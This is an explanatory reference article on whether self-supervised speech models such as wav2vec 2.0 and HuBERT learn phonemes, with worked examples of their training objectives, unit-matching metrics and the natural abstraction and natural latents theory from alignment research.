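# Do self-supervised speech models converge on phonemes, and what that says about natural abstractions

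## Phonemes, allophones, syllables and the models that learn from sound alone

Self-supervised speech models are neural networks that learn from recordings of speech without transcripts or labels. They learn by predicting hidden stretches of each recording from the rest. Engineers build them mainly as a basis for speech recognition. Linguists divide speech into phonemes, the small set of sounds that a language uses to tell words apart, and into larger units such as syllables. A network trained only on recordings might learn the same divisions, or it might learn others that work just as well for prediction. The outcome bears on both the study of language and the natural abstraction hypothesis, a claim in AI alignment theory that many kinds of mind will settle on the same concepts.

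### Sounds and the words they distinguish

A phone is a speech sound described by how a speaker makes it and how it sounds, whatever its role in a language. Linguists write phones in square brackets. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes consonants by where and how the speaker obstructs the air. For [p], the lips close completely and then release. For [s], the tongue comes close to the ridge behind the upper teeth, and air hisses through the narrow gap. The vocal folds vibrate during [b], [d] and [z] but not during [p], [t] and [s], a difference known as voicing. During [m] and [n], air escapes through the nose. Vowels differ mainly in how high the tongue is, how far forward its highest point is, and whether the lips are rounded.

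A phoneme is a class of phones that a language treats as one sound for telling words apart, and linguists write it between slashes. The standard evidence that two sounds are separate phonemes is a minimal pair, two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound. "Pat" and "bat" show that /p/ and /b/ are separate phonemes in English. *English Sounds in Context* (2020) traces the idea of the phoneme to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom phonemes had no defining property except being distinct from one another. On that view, a description of one sound alone could not identify its phoneme.

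Phonological features are the properties, such as voicing and nasality, that group phonemes and set them apart. /p/ and /b/ differ only in voicing, as do /t/ and /d/. Features matter because sound patterns often apply to a whole group of phonemes. For example, English speakers add a puff of breath, called aspiration, to /p/, /t/ and /k/ at the start of "pat", "tap" and "cap". The open textbook Essentials of Linguistics calls a group like /p/, /t/ and /k/ a natural class.

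English has at least two phones that realise the phoneme /p/, [pʰ] with a puff of breath and [p] without one, as in "spat". Linguists call them allophones of /p/. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) uses the *l* sounds of "lean" and "milk" to introduce the distinction between phonemes and allophones. The *l* of "milk" is "dark", meaning that the back of the tongue is raised, while the *l* of "lean" is "clear". Listeners can hear the difference, but no two English words differ only in which *l* they contain, so beginning "lean" with a dark *l* makes the accent sound odd without changing the word.

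In accents that have both kinds of *l*, clear *l* comes before a vowel in the same syllable and dark *l* after one. When two phones never occur in the same surroundings, linguists say that they are in complementary distribution and take this as evidence for a single phoneme. This evidence is not enough by itself. English [h] occurs only at the start of a syllable and [ŋ], the last sound of "sing", only at the end, but linguists don't group them as one phoneme. Macquarie University's *Phoneme and allophone* therefore also requires allophones to be phonetically similar, though similarity is a matter of judgement.

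Which sounds count as the same phoneme depends on the language. In English, [t] and [tʰ] are variants of /t/, while in Central Thai they are separate phonemes. A learner that sorted sounds by acoustic similarity alone would have no reason to group these two together in English but not in Thai.

In English, /b/ at the start of a word often has little or no voicing before the lips open, so it resembles an unaspirated [p]. Martin and colleagues point out that this phone, heard in isolation, could belong to /p/, as in "speak", or to /b/, as in "beak". Phonologists call this neutralisation. A list matching each phone to one phoneme would therefore fail even for a single language, because the right phoneme can depend on the neighbouring sounds.

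A syllable is a larger unit built around a vowel or vowel-like sound, the nucleus. It may also have consonants before the nucleus (the onset) and after it (the coda). "Dog" is one syllable with the onset [d] and the coda [g], while "catnip" has two syllables. Languages restrict which sounds can fill these positions. For example, no English syllable can begin with [zdr]. A network that predicts missing sound can benefit from these restrictions because they make some continuations far more likely than others.

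### What recordings leave out

*Distribution of phones*, from an online textbook hosted by Indiana University, asks students what someone could learn about the sounds of an unfamiliar language from recorded sentences, without knowing what they mean or where words begin and end. The models are in the same situation. A patient listener could learn, among other things, which sounds occur, for example by finding the five points around which Spanish vowels cluster in the space of possible vowels. But according to the textbook, a learner must attend to meaning to learn which differences distinguish words.

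The textbook's worked example, an invented language with 28 recorded forms, helps in judging that claim. [pi] means "rock" and [pe] means "sun", so /i/ and /e/ are separate phonemes. [nasa] means "tree" and [ŋasa] means "hand", so /n/ and /ŋ/ are separate too. [su] and [zu] also differ in one sound, but both mean "mother", so [s] and [z] are variants of one phoneme. Without the translations, the last two pairs look alike, because in each, two similar consonants occur in the same position before the same vowel.

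Complementary distribution seems to work better, because it depends on a phone's surroundings rather than on meaning. In the invented language, [p] occurs only at the start of words and [b] only between vowels inside them, so the textbook assigns both to /p/. The same steps reduce eleven consonant phones to seven phonemes. But every word ends in a vowel, so in running speech a [p] at the start of a word would usually stand between two vowels, as [b] does. A learner who could not tell where words begin would therefore miss the pattern. It would first have to find the words, perhaps by noticing stretches of sound that recur. This is harder than the textbook procedure but not obviously impossible, and a model trained on hundreds of hours of speech has many recurrences to work with.

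All of this assumes that the phones have already been identified, but a recording contains only changes in air pressure over time. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) lists three difficulties for a learning system: each utterance contains many sounds, no inventory of them exists in advance, and they vary in length with nothing to mark where one stops. Silence is a poor guide to the boundaries, because a [b] contains a moment of near-silence while the lips are shut, and adjacent words often run together without a gap. Even experts need help finding the boundaries. For TIMIT, a widely used collection of 6,300 sentences read by 630 American speakers, a program aligned the phones with the sound and people then corrected the boundaries by hand.

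Neighbouring sounds also overlap, which phoneticians call coarticulation. The lips already round for the vowel of "soup" during the [s], so this [s] differs from the [s] of "seat". In relaxed speech whole sounds disappear. Jurafsky and Martin show a telephone caller saying "they're kind of in between right now" without the final consonants of "kind" and "right", and with the [v] of "of" attached to the start of the next word.

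Speech also varies with the speaker's vocal tract, accent and microphone. The same vowel from a child and from a man can differ more acoustically than two different vowels from one person. Speech scientists call the general difficulty the lack of invariance, and *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a challenge for both people and machines. Some theories of human perception hold that listeners need to be sensitive to symbolic categories to overcome it. Networks that process continuous sound without such categories built in can be used to test those theories.

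### Frames and layers

The models in this literature share most of their architecture. Their input is a digital recording with 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. The recording first passes through seven convolutional layers, each of which slides a set of small filters along its input and outputs a shorter sequence. The first layer moves its filters five steps at a time and the other six move theirs two, so together they shorten the sequence by a factor of 5 × 2⁶, or 320, which leaves 50 vectors per second. Each vector represents one frame. Frames start 20 milliseconds apart, but each draws on about 25 milliseconds of sound, so neighbouring frames overlap slightly.

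A frame is much shorter than a typical phone. Jurafsky and Martin show a recording of the sentence "she just had a baby" that lasts 1.06 seconds and contains 13 phones, so each phone averages about 80 milliseconds, or four frames. Nothing in the architecture groups a phone's frames together.

The frame vectors then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers that each recompute every frame's vector using information from all the other frames in the recording. The standard "base" models have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. After several layers, the vector for a frame in the middle of "milk" can carry information about the sound at that instant, the [m] before it and the [k] after it. Researchers can read out the vectors at any layer, so they have to choose which layer to examine in each study. To get one vector for a whole phone, Martin and colleagues average the vectors of all the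 frames that the phone overlaps, and other researchers do the same for syllables and words.

### wav2vec 2.0: picking out the missing segment

The models differ in their training task. Later models followed the approach of *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), by Baevski and colleagues at Facebook AI. After the convolutional layers produce their vectors, the training program picks random starting points and replaces each of the ten frames from there with the same placeholder vector. The spans may overlap, and about 49% of all frames are hidden. Ten frames last 200 milliseconds, longer than most phones, so the network usually cannot fill a gap by extending the sound on either side.

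The network does not have to reconstruct the missing sound. It has to recognise it in a line-up. A separate part of the model, the quantiser, takes the original vector for each hidden frame and replaces it with an entry from a learned codebook, a fixed-size list of standard vectors. In fact there are two codebooks of 320 entries each, and the quantiser joins one entry from each list, which allows 102,400 combinations. For every hidden frame the transformer must pick out the true quantised vector from among 100 distractors, which the program takes from other hidden frames of the same utterance. If *c* is the transformer's output at frame *t*, *q* the true vector and *Q* the set of all 101 candidates, training minimises

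$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q} \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and κ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula favours the closest match. The value is low when the output lies close to the true vector and far from the distractors.

The distractors affect what the network learns because they come from the same speaker and microphone as the correct answer. Information about the voice or the room therefore does little to identify the right candidate. The candidates differ mostly in what the person was saying at that moment, along with pitch and loudness, so the task favours information about speech sounds even though it uses no labels for them.

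A second term in the training objective rewards using the whole codebook, since otherwise the quantiser could make the task trivial by mapping everything to a few entries. The codebooks and the rest of the network learn together, so the targets shift during training.

### HuBERT: predicting cluster labels

Hsu and colleagues separated labeling from prediction in HuBERT. A clustering program first labels every frame, and the network then learns to predict the labels of hidden frames. Training repeats both steps in rounds.

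1. The program computes 39 numbers for each frame of 960 hours of English audiobooks, the LibriSpeech collection. These are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of which frequencies are strong at that moment, together with how fast the summary is changing.
2. It sorts the frames into 100 clusters by their MFCCs. The number of its cluster becomes each frame's label.
3. The network receives the recordings with spans of ten frames hidden, as in wav2vec 2.0, and learns to predict the labels of the hidden frames. This round takes 250,000 training steps.
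4. The program discards the old labels. It runs the recordings through the trained network, takes the vectors from the sixth transformer layer, and sorts them into 500 new clusters.
5. A network trains on the new labels for another 400,000 steps. The result is the standard base model.

The prediction works by comparison. Each cluster has its own learned vector, the network compares its output for a frame with all of them, and a formula like the one above converts the similarities into probabilities. If *M* is the set of hidden frames, *z* the label of a frame and *X̃* the recording with its gaps, training minimises

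$$-\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

The training loss is summed only over hidden frames. Hsu and colleagues explain that if it were summed over visible frames instead, the network would do little more than imitate the clustering program. To predict hidden frames, the network has to work out from the surroundings what was probably there, which requires representing both the sounds it receives and the order in which sounds tend to follow one another.

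The network can learn something useful from the labels of step 2 even though they are crude. Hsu and colleagues argue that the labels' consistency matters more than their correctness. As long as similar sounds mostly get the same label, the sequence of labels has a structure that the network can learn, and its inner vectors then provide better material for the next clustering.

HuBERT uses no transcripts, but knowledge about human hearing enters through its first set of labels, which come from clustering MFCCs. The "mel" in MFCC is a pitch scale that psychologists built from human judgements so that equal steps sound equal to listeners. On this scale the step from 100 to 200 hertz is almost seven times as large as the step from 5,000 to 5,100. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the speech recognition chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, say that MFCCs emphasise the aspects of sound that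 help to detect phonetic units, and that the first clusters bias the model towards phonetic representations. wav2vec 2.0 takes its targets from the raw waveform and lacks this head start. This difference matters for any argument from these models to what an arbitrary learner would find.

Later designs vary the same scheme. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept HuBERT's label prediction but mixed noise or a second voice into some recordings, so the network had to predict the labels of the original speech. It trained its largest model on 94,000 hours of audio. *SpidR* (Poli, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate rounds by using two networks, a "student" and a "teacher" that is a slowly updated average of the student. At each of its last eight layers, the student predicts the cluster labels from the same layer of the teacher.

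Researchers still commonly study the designs of 2020 and 2021. Jurafsky and Martin still teach HuBERT as their main example of a self-supervised speech model. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six new networks on 831 hours of spoken Dutch: two with the wav2vec 2.0 task, two with HuBERT's first round of training and two with its second. They kept the data and architecture nearly constant, so they can separate the effect of the task from the effect of repeating the clustering. The two networks in each pair start from different random values, which gives some check on whether a result is due to chance.

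### From vectors to learned units

The vectors inside a network are continuous, and phonemes are discrete. To compare them, researchers often turn each vector into a label, here called a learned unit. The usual tool is k-means, the algorithm that also produces HuBERT's training labels. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* points, called centroids, among the vectors. It then repeats two steps. First it assigns every vector to the nearest centroid:

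$$\mathrm{cluster}(v) = \arg\min_{j} \lVert v - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where μ with the subscript *j* is the position of centroid *j*. Then it moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it. When the centroids stop moving, the number of the nearest one serves as the label for any frame, including frames from new recordings. Some models supply labels without this extra step. SpidR's prediction heads, the small output layers that guess the teacher's labels, already assign each frame to one of 256 classes.

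A second of speech thus becomes a string of 50 labels. K-means labels each frame separately, so a vowel that lasts 100 milliseconds gets five labels, which may or may not be the same. A [b] could easily get one label for the closed lips and another for the release. K-means also has no information about which sound differences distinguish words. It groups vectors by distance, so whether [p] and [pʰ] share a label depends on how far apart the network has placed them.

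The researcher also chooses the number of units, *k*. English has around forty phonemes, depending on the accent and the analysis, while the clusterings above use 100, 256 or 500 classes. Hsu and colleagues note that different values of *k* produce coarser or finer categories, from broad classes such as vowel and consonant to fragments of a single phone.

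## What the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts for speech

In his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the observation that most of the detail inside a physical system makes no difference to anything far away from it, where "far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or separated by a lot of noise. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. In a closed box of bouncing balls, tiny uncertainties grow with every collision until nobody can tell where any one ball will be, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume stay the same.

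Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

People care about things like trees and other people, not the positions of particles, so anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values must convey those concepts to it. That would be much easier if AI systems learned approximately the same concepts by themselves.

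The recording of "she just had a baby" described earlier, about 17,000 measurements of air pressure, illustrates abstractability. Its phonemic transcript is thirteen symbols from an inventory of forty, which carry at most about 69 bits, and this is enough to recover the words. But a friend who passes on the news the next day has probably forgotten the exact words and remembers who said them and how happy she sounded, which the transcript leaves out. Speech seems to have small summaries that matter at a distance, but it is less clear that phonemes are the summary, since meaning and the speaker's identity travel at least as far.

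Human-compatibility is also hard to apply to phonemes. Most English speakers can tell "pat" from "bat" but have never heard of phonemes, which are a linguist's concept. The phoneme counts as a human abstraction only if listeners rely on it without knowing it, and psycholinguists disagree about whether they do.

To test convergence, Wentworth suggests training a predictor in an environment whose abstractions are already known, then looking for those abstractions inside the predictor. Research on speech models comes close to this design, but it uses real recordings instead of a simulated environment and linguists' description of speech instead of known abstractions.

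The hypothesis covers "a wide variety" of systems and, in a short summary by Wentworth hosted by the Topos Institute, "most human concepts". Networks' success or failure at learning one concept would therefore neither establish nor refute it.

### Natural latents

The 2021 post gives no exact test for whether two systems have the same summary. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers a probabilistic one. A latent is a variable that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations, as the bias of a loaded die explains a run of sixes. A latent Λ is natural over observations *X*₁ to *X*ₙ if it meets two conditions.

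Mediation means that the observations are independent of one another for anyone who knows Λ:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i} P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy means that each observation on its own is enough to work out Λ, so that for every *i* there is a function with

$$\Lambda = f_i(X_i)$$

Λ must contain all the information that the observations share (mediation) and none that is peculiar to one of them (redundancy). Temperature nearly meets both conditions for a gas at equilibrium. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk of the gas give no further information about a distant chunk, and any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature.

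Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error in each:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(\Lambda,X)\,\Big\|\,P(\Lambda)\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)\Big)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}, \qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$$

The left-hand formula, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much dependence remains among the observations once Λ is known. The right-hand formula, an entropy, measures how much uncertainty about Λ remains after one observation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the outcome of a fair coin toss.

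In a milder form of redundancy, information only has to survive the loss of any single observation. One roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate as all of them. Wentworth and Lorell use this example and recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another. Each half alone reveals much more about the bias than a single roll does, and the error bounds improve.

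### What the translation theorem proves

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. For speech, Alice could be a linguist who explains recordings with phonemes, and Bob a neural network. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent contains hers, whatever latent he uses.

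The answer rests on a simpler theorem. Suppose that Λ meets the mediation condition and some other latent Λ′ meets the redundancy condition. Then Λ determines Λ′, up to a small error:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$$

Λ must include any information that one observation gives about the other. Each observation alone is enough to determine Λ′, so Λ must determine it too. So if Alice has a natural latent, she can recover it from any latent of Bob's that accounts for everything the two observations share.

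Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since *X*₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂. If Alice's latent is to be a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The assumptions are hard to meet when Bob is a speech model. Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same observations and assign the same probability to every combination of them, and Bob's latent must explain all of the dependence between the observations. But a trained network predicts imperfectly, and any single layer may not contain everything that two stretches of sound have in common.

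A natural latent does not always exist. Two observations have an exact one only if they are independent given some quantity that each observation fully determines. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to use natural latents where they exist, but their argument is intuitive, not a proof. They reason that a system with an internal bottleneck benefits from keeping the smallest sufficient summary, and that a system that must cope with missing inputs benefits from tracking information repeated across inputs.

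The theorem also concerns only the information in a latent, so two latents count as equivalent if each determines the other, however complicated the conversion. A network could therefore encode a natural latent in a form that no simple classifier could read.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to find natural latents in data without guessing them in advance, by redrawing every observation at random given all the others. This mostly preserves what the observations share and removes what is particular to each one. Wentworth and Lorell have also worked with a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which may stay partly random even given every observation. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, these are relatively easy to test for, since the test only requires finding three variables each of which mediates between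 the other two. The original proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does contained an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

### A phoneme heard through ten cues

The following example is this reference's own, not Wentworth and Lorell's. A speaker says either /p/ or /b/, with equal probability, so the phoneme carries one bit of information. A listener receives ten cues to the phoneme, such as the delay before the vocal folds start to vibrate, the loudness of the burst and the pitch at the start of the vowel. Each cue points to the wrong phoneme 10% of the time, and the errors are independent.

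The phoneme meets the mediation condition exactly, because for someone who knows it the cues have nothing left in common. Redundancy is another matter. After one cue, the remaining doubt is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\ \text{bits}$$

This is nearly half of the total information. When each of the two observations is a single cue, the theorem's bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost uninformative because the variable contains only one bit.

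Any nine of the cues do far better. A majority vote among them goes wrong only if at least five are wrong:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{9-k}\approx 0.0009$$

The listener can lose any one cue and still recover the phoneme with an error of about 0.09%. Grouping the cues helps, as it does for the die. If they are split into two groups of five, each group leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the phoneme, and the bound falls to about 0.09 bits. Any latent that accounts for what the two groups share must contain nearly all the information about the phoneme.

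If every cue also reveals, without error, which of two equally likely people is speaking, then one group of cues helps predict the other even when the phoneme is known, because both groups reveal the speaker. The phoneme alone therefore fails mediation by one bit. With ten separate cues instead of two groups, it fails by nine bits, because the formula counts the speaker bit once for every cue after the first. The phoneme and the speaker together restore mediation, and either group still reveals both almost perfectly.

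The natural latent is now the pair of phoneme and speaker. A network could store it as four labels, one for each combination, without having a single label for /p/. This would lose no information, since merging the labels that share a phoneme recovers that phoneme. The theorem still guarantees that the network encodes the phoneme, because the phoneme remains redundant across the groups, but it doesn't guarantee that the network represents the phoneme separately from the voice.

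### Which observations would single out the phoneme

Real speech has many counterparts to the speaker bit, and which ones matter depends on what counts as an observation. If the observations are the frames of a single [b], they share a speaker, a microphone, a room and perhaps the influence of the neighbouring vowel. A frame recorded while the lips are shut may also be too quiet to distinguish /b/ from /d/. If these frames have a natural latent at all, it is something like "this sound, from this person, in this room, before this vowel".

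Recordings of many people saying the same word are more promising. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose "pat" or "bat", and a hundred people in different rooms each say the chosen word. The voices and rooms differ, so they aren't part of what the recordings share. One clear recording is enough to identify the word. Once you know the word, you can learn little more about one person's recording from another's, apart from any accent they share. The natural latent is therefore close to a single bit, the difference between /p/ and /b/.

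This result depends on choosing two words that form a minimal pair. If the word can be any in the vocabulary, the hundred recordings have that word in common, and a string of phonemes is only one way to write it down. Numbers from 1 to 50,000 would identify the words equally well, ignoring pairs that sound alike, such as "sea" and "see". The theorem treats the two codes as equivalent. The advantage of phonemes is that they need fewer symbols, about forty for every word in the language, but neither condition measures that.

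The experiment also cannot separate the phoneme from its allophone. English speakers normally begin "pat" with [pʰ], so the shared bit could stand for that phone just as well as for /p/. Connecting [pʰ] with the [p] of "spat" would require observations from different words, grouped by someone who already knew that the two sounds belong together.

Speech models have neither arrangement, because their observations are the visible and hidden parts of one recording of one speaker. As explained earlier, the wav2vec 2.0 task does little to make the network encode the speaker's voice, but the hidden stretches usually cover whole phones. The surrounding sound helps predict what is missing, partly through coarticulation and partly by limiting which syllables and words would fit. A natural latent across such a gap might as easily be a syllable or a word as a phoneme.

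### Two neighbouring claims

*Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that Wentworth's programme has the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full-time. The entry's related topics include two other claims about convergence, which make different predictions.

The first is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on one statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they find each input's nearest neighbours, the inputs each network treats as most similar to it, and compute the share that the two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models when given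 captions of the pictures the vision models saw, though the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects strong similarity with some noise or weak similarity with large differences still to be explained.

They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, corresponds to exactly one underlying event and loses nothing. Some networks learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. In this world, the best such network has vectors *f* that satisfy

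$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where the numerator is the probability of finding the two observations near each other. Because nothing gets lost, this ratio is the same for pictures, sentences and the events themselves, so every such network arrives at the same similarities.

Speech breaks the assumption because a recording contains a voice and its transcript does not. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases the information shared by the two inputs limits how far agreement can rise. The formula also contains no categories. Applied to speech sounds, it would give [s] and [t] a high score if they often occur together, which does not make them the same phoneme.

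*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that part of the reported convergence comes from how similarity is measured. Many common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in the vectors, even when the two networks are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling how the inputs are paired and measuring the scores that arise by chance. After the correction, the trend towards overall agreement largely disappears. Networks still agree significantly on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on these neighbour relationships.

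Philosophical objections concern the claim that networks converge on a model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they cannot converge to the statistical model Huh and colleagues describe, because that model is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates a modest reading, that networks come to share a model of whatever generates their data, from a stronger one, that they recover the structure of reality. The modest reading is the natural one for speech, because people generate the data by talking.

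According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, learners form similar abstractions when they have similar data, tasks and constraints, and may form different ones when any of these changes. The hypothesis is modelled on evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies, although the dolphin's ancestors lived on land, because both need to swim fast through water. Squid hunt in the same sea but look quite different, partly because they have no backbone. If the hypothesis is right, agreement between learners is evidence about the circumstances they share, and only sometimes about the world. A natural latent would be one of several causes of agreement.

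The models described earlier have much in common, including their architecture and often the audiobooks they train on. Some of what they share comes from humans. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current AI systems converge on the statistics of a human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories. The mel scale, which was used to make HuBERT's first labels, is a good example of such a filter.

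### Four senses of "converging on phonemes"

A researcher who reports that a model has learned phonemes may mean any of the following, listed roughly from weak to strong.

1. Phonemes can be decoded. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's vectors with phoneme labels, can tell which phoneme a frame belongs to. The labels come from the researcher, so success shows that the information is present and not that the model sorts sounds in this way.
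2. Phonemes organise the geometry. Vectors for the same phoneme lie closer together than vectors for different ones. The usual measure is the ABX error, the share of trials in which a sound X lies closer to an example of another category than to an example of its own. Chance is 50%.
3. Learned units match phonemes many-to-one. Each unit belongs to a single phoneme, but several units may belong to the same one, as with the four labels for two phonemes and two speakers.
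4. Learned units match phonemes one-to-one. Each phoneme has exactly one unit and each unit exactly one phoneme.

The order is not strict in the middle. A model could place [pʰ] and [p] in two tight clusters far apart, which would give pure units but poor geometry for /p/.

For senses 3 and 4 a common measure is phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears when one knows the unit:

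$$\mathrm{PNMI}=1-\frac{H(\text{phone}\mid\text{unit})}{H(\text{phone})}$$

PNMI does not penalize splitting a phone among many units. If every frame in the collection had its own unit, PNMI would be 1, so a high value supports at most a many-to-one match of units to phones.

The three claims in the natural abstraction hypothesis predict different things about speech. Abstractability implies only that speech has some compact summary. Convergence implies that separately trained networks will agree with one another, though not necessarily on units that linguists recognise. Only human-compatibility predicts phonemes, and only if people use them. The hypothesis also has a looser form, in which there is a limited set of good abstractions and each learner learns some of them. Phones, features, syllables and words could all be in that set, so a network that learned syllables but not phonemes would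 fit the looser form and count against the strict one.

The theory of natural latents gives a more definite answer if its assumptions hold. If the phoneme is redundant across a network's observations, any latent that explains what the observations share must contain the phoneme, which is sense 1 with an arbitrarily powerful probe. If the network's latent is itself natural and takes discrete values, each value should correspond to one phoneme, which is sense 3. Sense 4 would follow only if the phoneme alone mediated between the observations, leaving no shared information about voice, accent or context. The theory implies nothing about sense 2, because converting one latent into an equivalent one can change distances arbitrarily.

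The Platonic hypothesis concerns the geometry that different networks share. It implies that larger and more capable speech models will represent the same sounds as similar. In the version of Gröger and colleagues, it implies that each sound will have the same neighbours across these models. Those neighbours could match across models without belonging to the same phoneme.

The convergent abstraction hypothesis is compatible with all four senses. Unlike Wentworth's hypothesis, it predicts that the result will change with the training task, the data and the architecture, and that models will come closest to phonemes when their task is most like a listener's. Finding the same units in another HuBERT trained on audiobooks would therefore do little to distinguish the two hypotheses. Comparing networks that differ in only one respect, such as the Dutch ones studied by de Heer Kloots and colleagues,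 is more informative.

The result for sense 4 also depends partly on how many units the researcher chooses. 500 units cannot match forty phonemes one-to-one, whatever the network has learned. A fair test needs about as many units as there are phonemes, or a method that infers the number from the data.

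## How closely learned units match phoneme inventories

Comparing learned units with phonemes requires recordings in which every frame has a unit label from the model and a phoneme label. The phoneme labels usually come from forced alignment, in which a program looks up each word of the transcript in a pronouncing dictionary and works out when each sound starts and stops. The dictionary gives "pat" and "spat" the same /p/, so the aspirated [pʰ] in "pat" and the unaspirated [p] in "spat" share a label. Several of the measures below have "phone" in their names, but on such data they measure agreement with phonemes.

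### Measures that count frames

Hsu and colleagues proposed three measures of agreement between phone labels and learned units when they introduced HuBERT. All three are computed from a table whose entry *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of all frames that have phone label *i* and unit *j*.

For phone purity, each unit stands for the phone it most often occurs with. Phone purity is the share of frames that this rule gets right:

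$$\text{phone purity}=\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,p(i,j)$$

Cluster purity reverses the roles. It is the share of frames that have the most common unit for their phone:

$$\text{cluster purity}=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,p(i,j)$$

In terms of the same table, the PNMI formula from the previous section becomes:

$$\mathrm{PNMI}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}p(i,j)\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\sum_i p(i)\log p(i)}$$

Suppose that a recording contains only [s] and [m], equally often, and that the model splits each of them evenly over two units:

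| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [s] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| [m] | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every unit belongs to a single phone, so phone purity is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and PNMI is also 1. But the most common unit for each of [s] and [m] covers only half of that phone's frames, so cluster purity is 0.5. Phone purity and PNMI can therefore both be perfect without a one-to-one match. A model that gave every frame the same unit would have a cluster purity of 1, but a phone purity of 0.5 and a PNMI of 0. The match is one-to-one only if both purities are 1.

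The number of units affects all three scores. When Hsu and colleagues clustered the same vectors from the sixth layer of a first-round HuBERT into 500 units instead of 100, PNMI rose from 0.575 to 0.686. Cluster purity usually falls as units are added, so Hsu and colleagues advise comparing purities only between sets of the same size.

### Measures that compare sounds and sequences

Researchers can compute the ABX error directly from a model's vectors, without units. In the usual version, A, B and X are stretches of three phonemes that differ only in the middle one, as "bag" and "beg" do. A program aligns the frames of two recordings, stretching one where necessary, and averages the distances between them. X may come from the same speaker as A and B or from someone else. Researchers can also run the test on units by treating each one as a label. Two frames then either match or don't, so any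 two different units count as equally far apart, even if they represent similar sounds.

Phone error rate compares sequences. The researcher translates each unit into a phoneme, collapses runs of the same phoneme into one, and counts the edits that separate the result from the transcription:

$$\text{phone error rate}=\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{phonemes in the transcription}}$$

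The rate can exceed 100% because nothing limits the number of insertions. Suppose "milk" lasts 13 frames, and the translated units are m m n m ɪ ɪ ɛ ɪ l l k t k. Ten of the 13 frames are right. After collapsing, the sequence is m n m ɪ ɛ ɪ l k t k, which has ten phonemes where the transcription has four. The six extra phonemes give an error rate of 150%. A single wrong frame in the middle of a phoneme adds two insertions, the wrong phoneme and the second half of the phoneme it splits.

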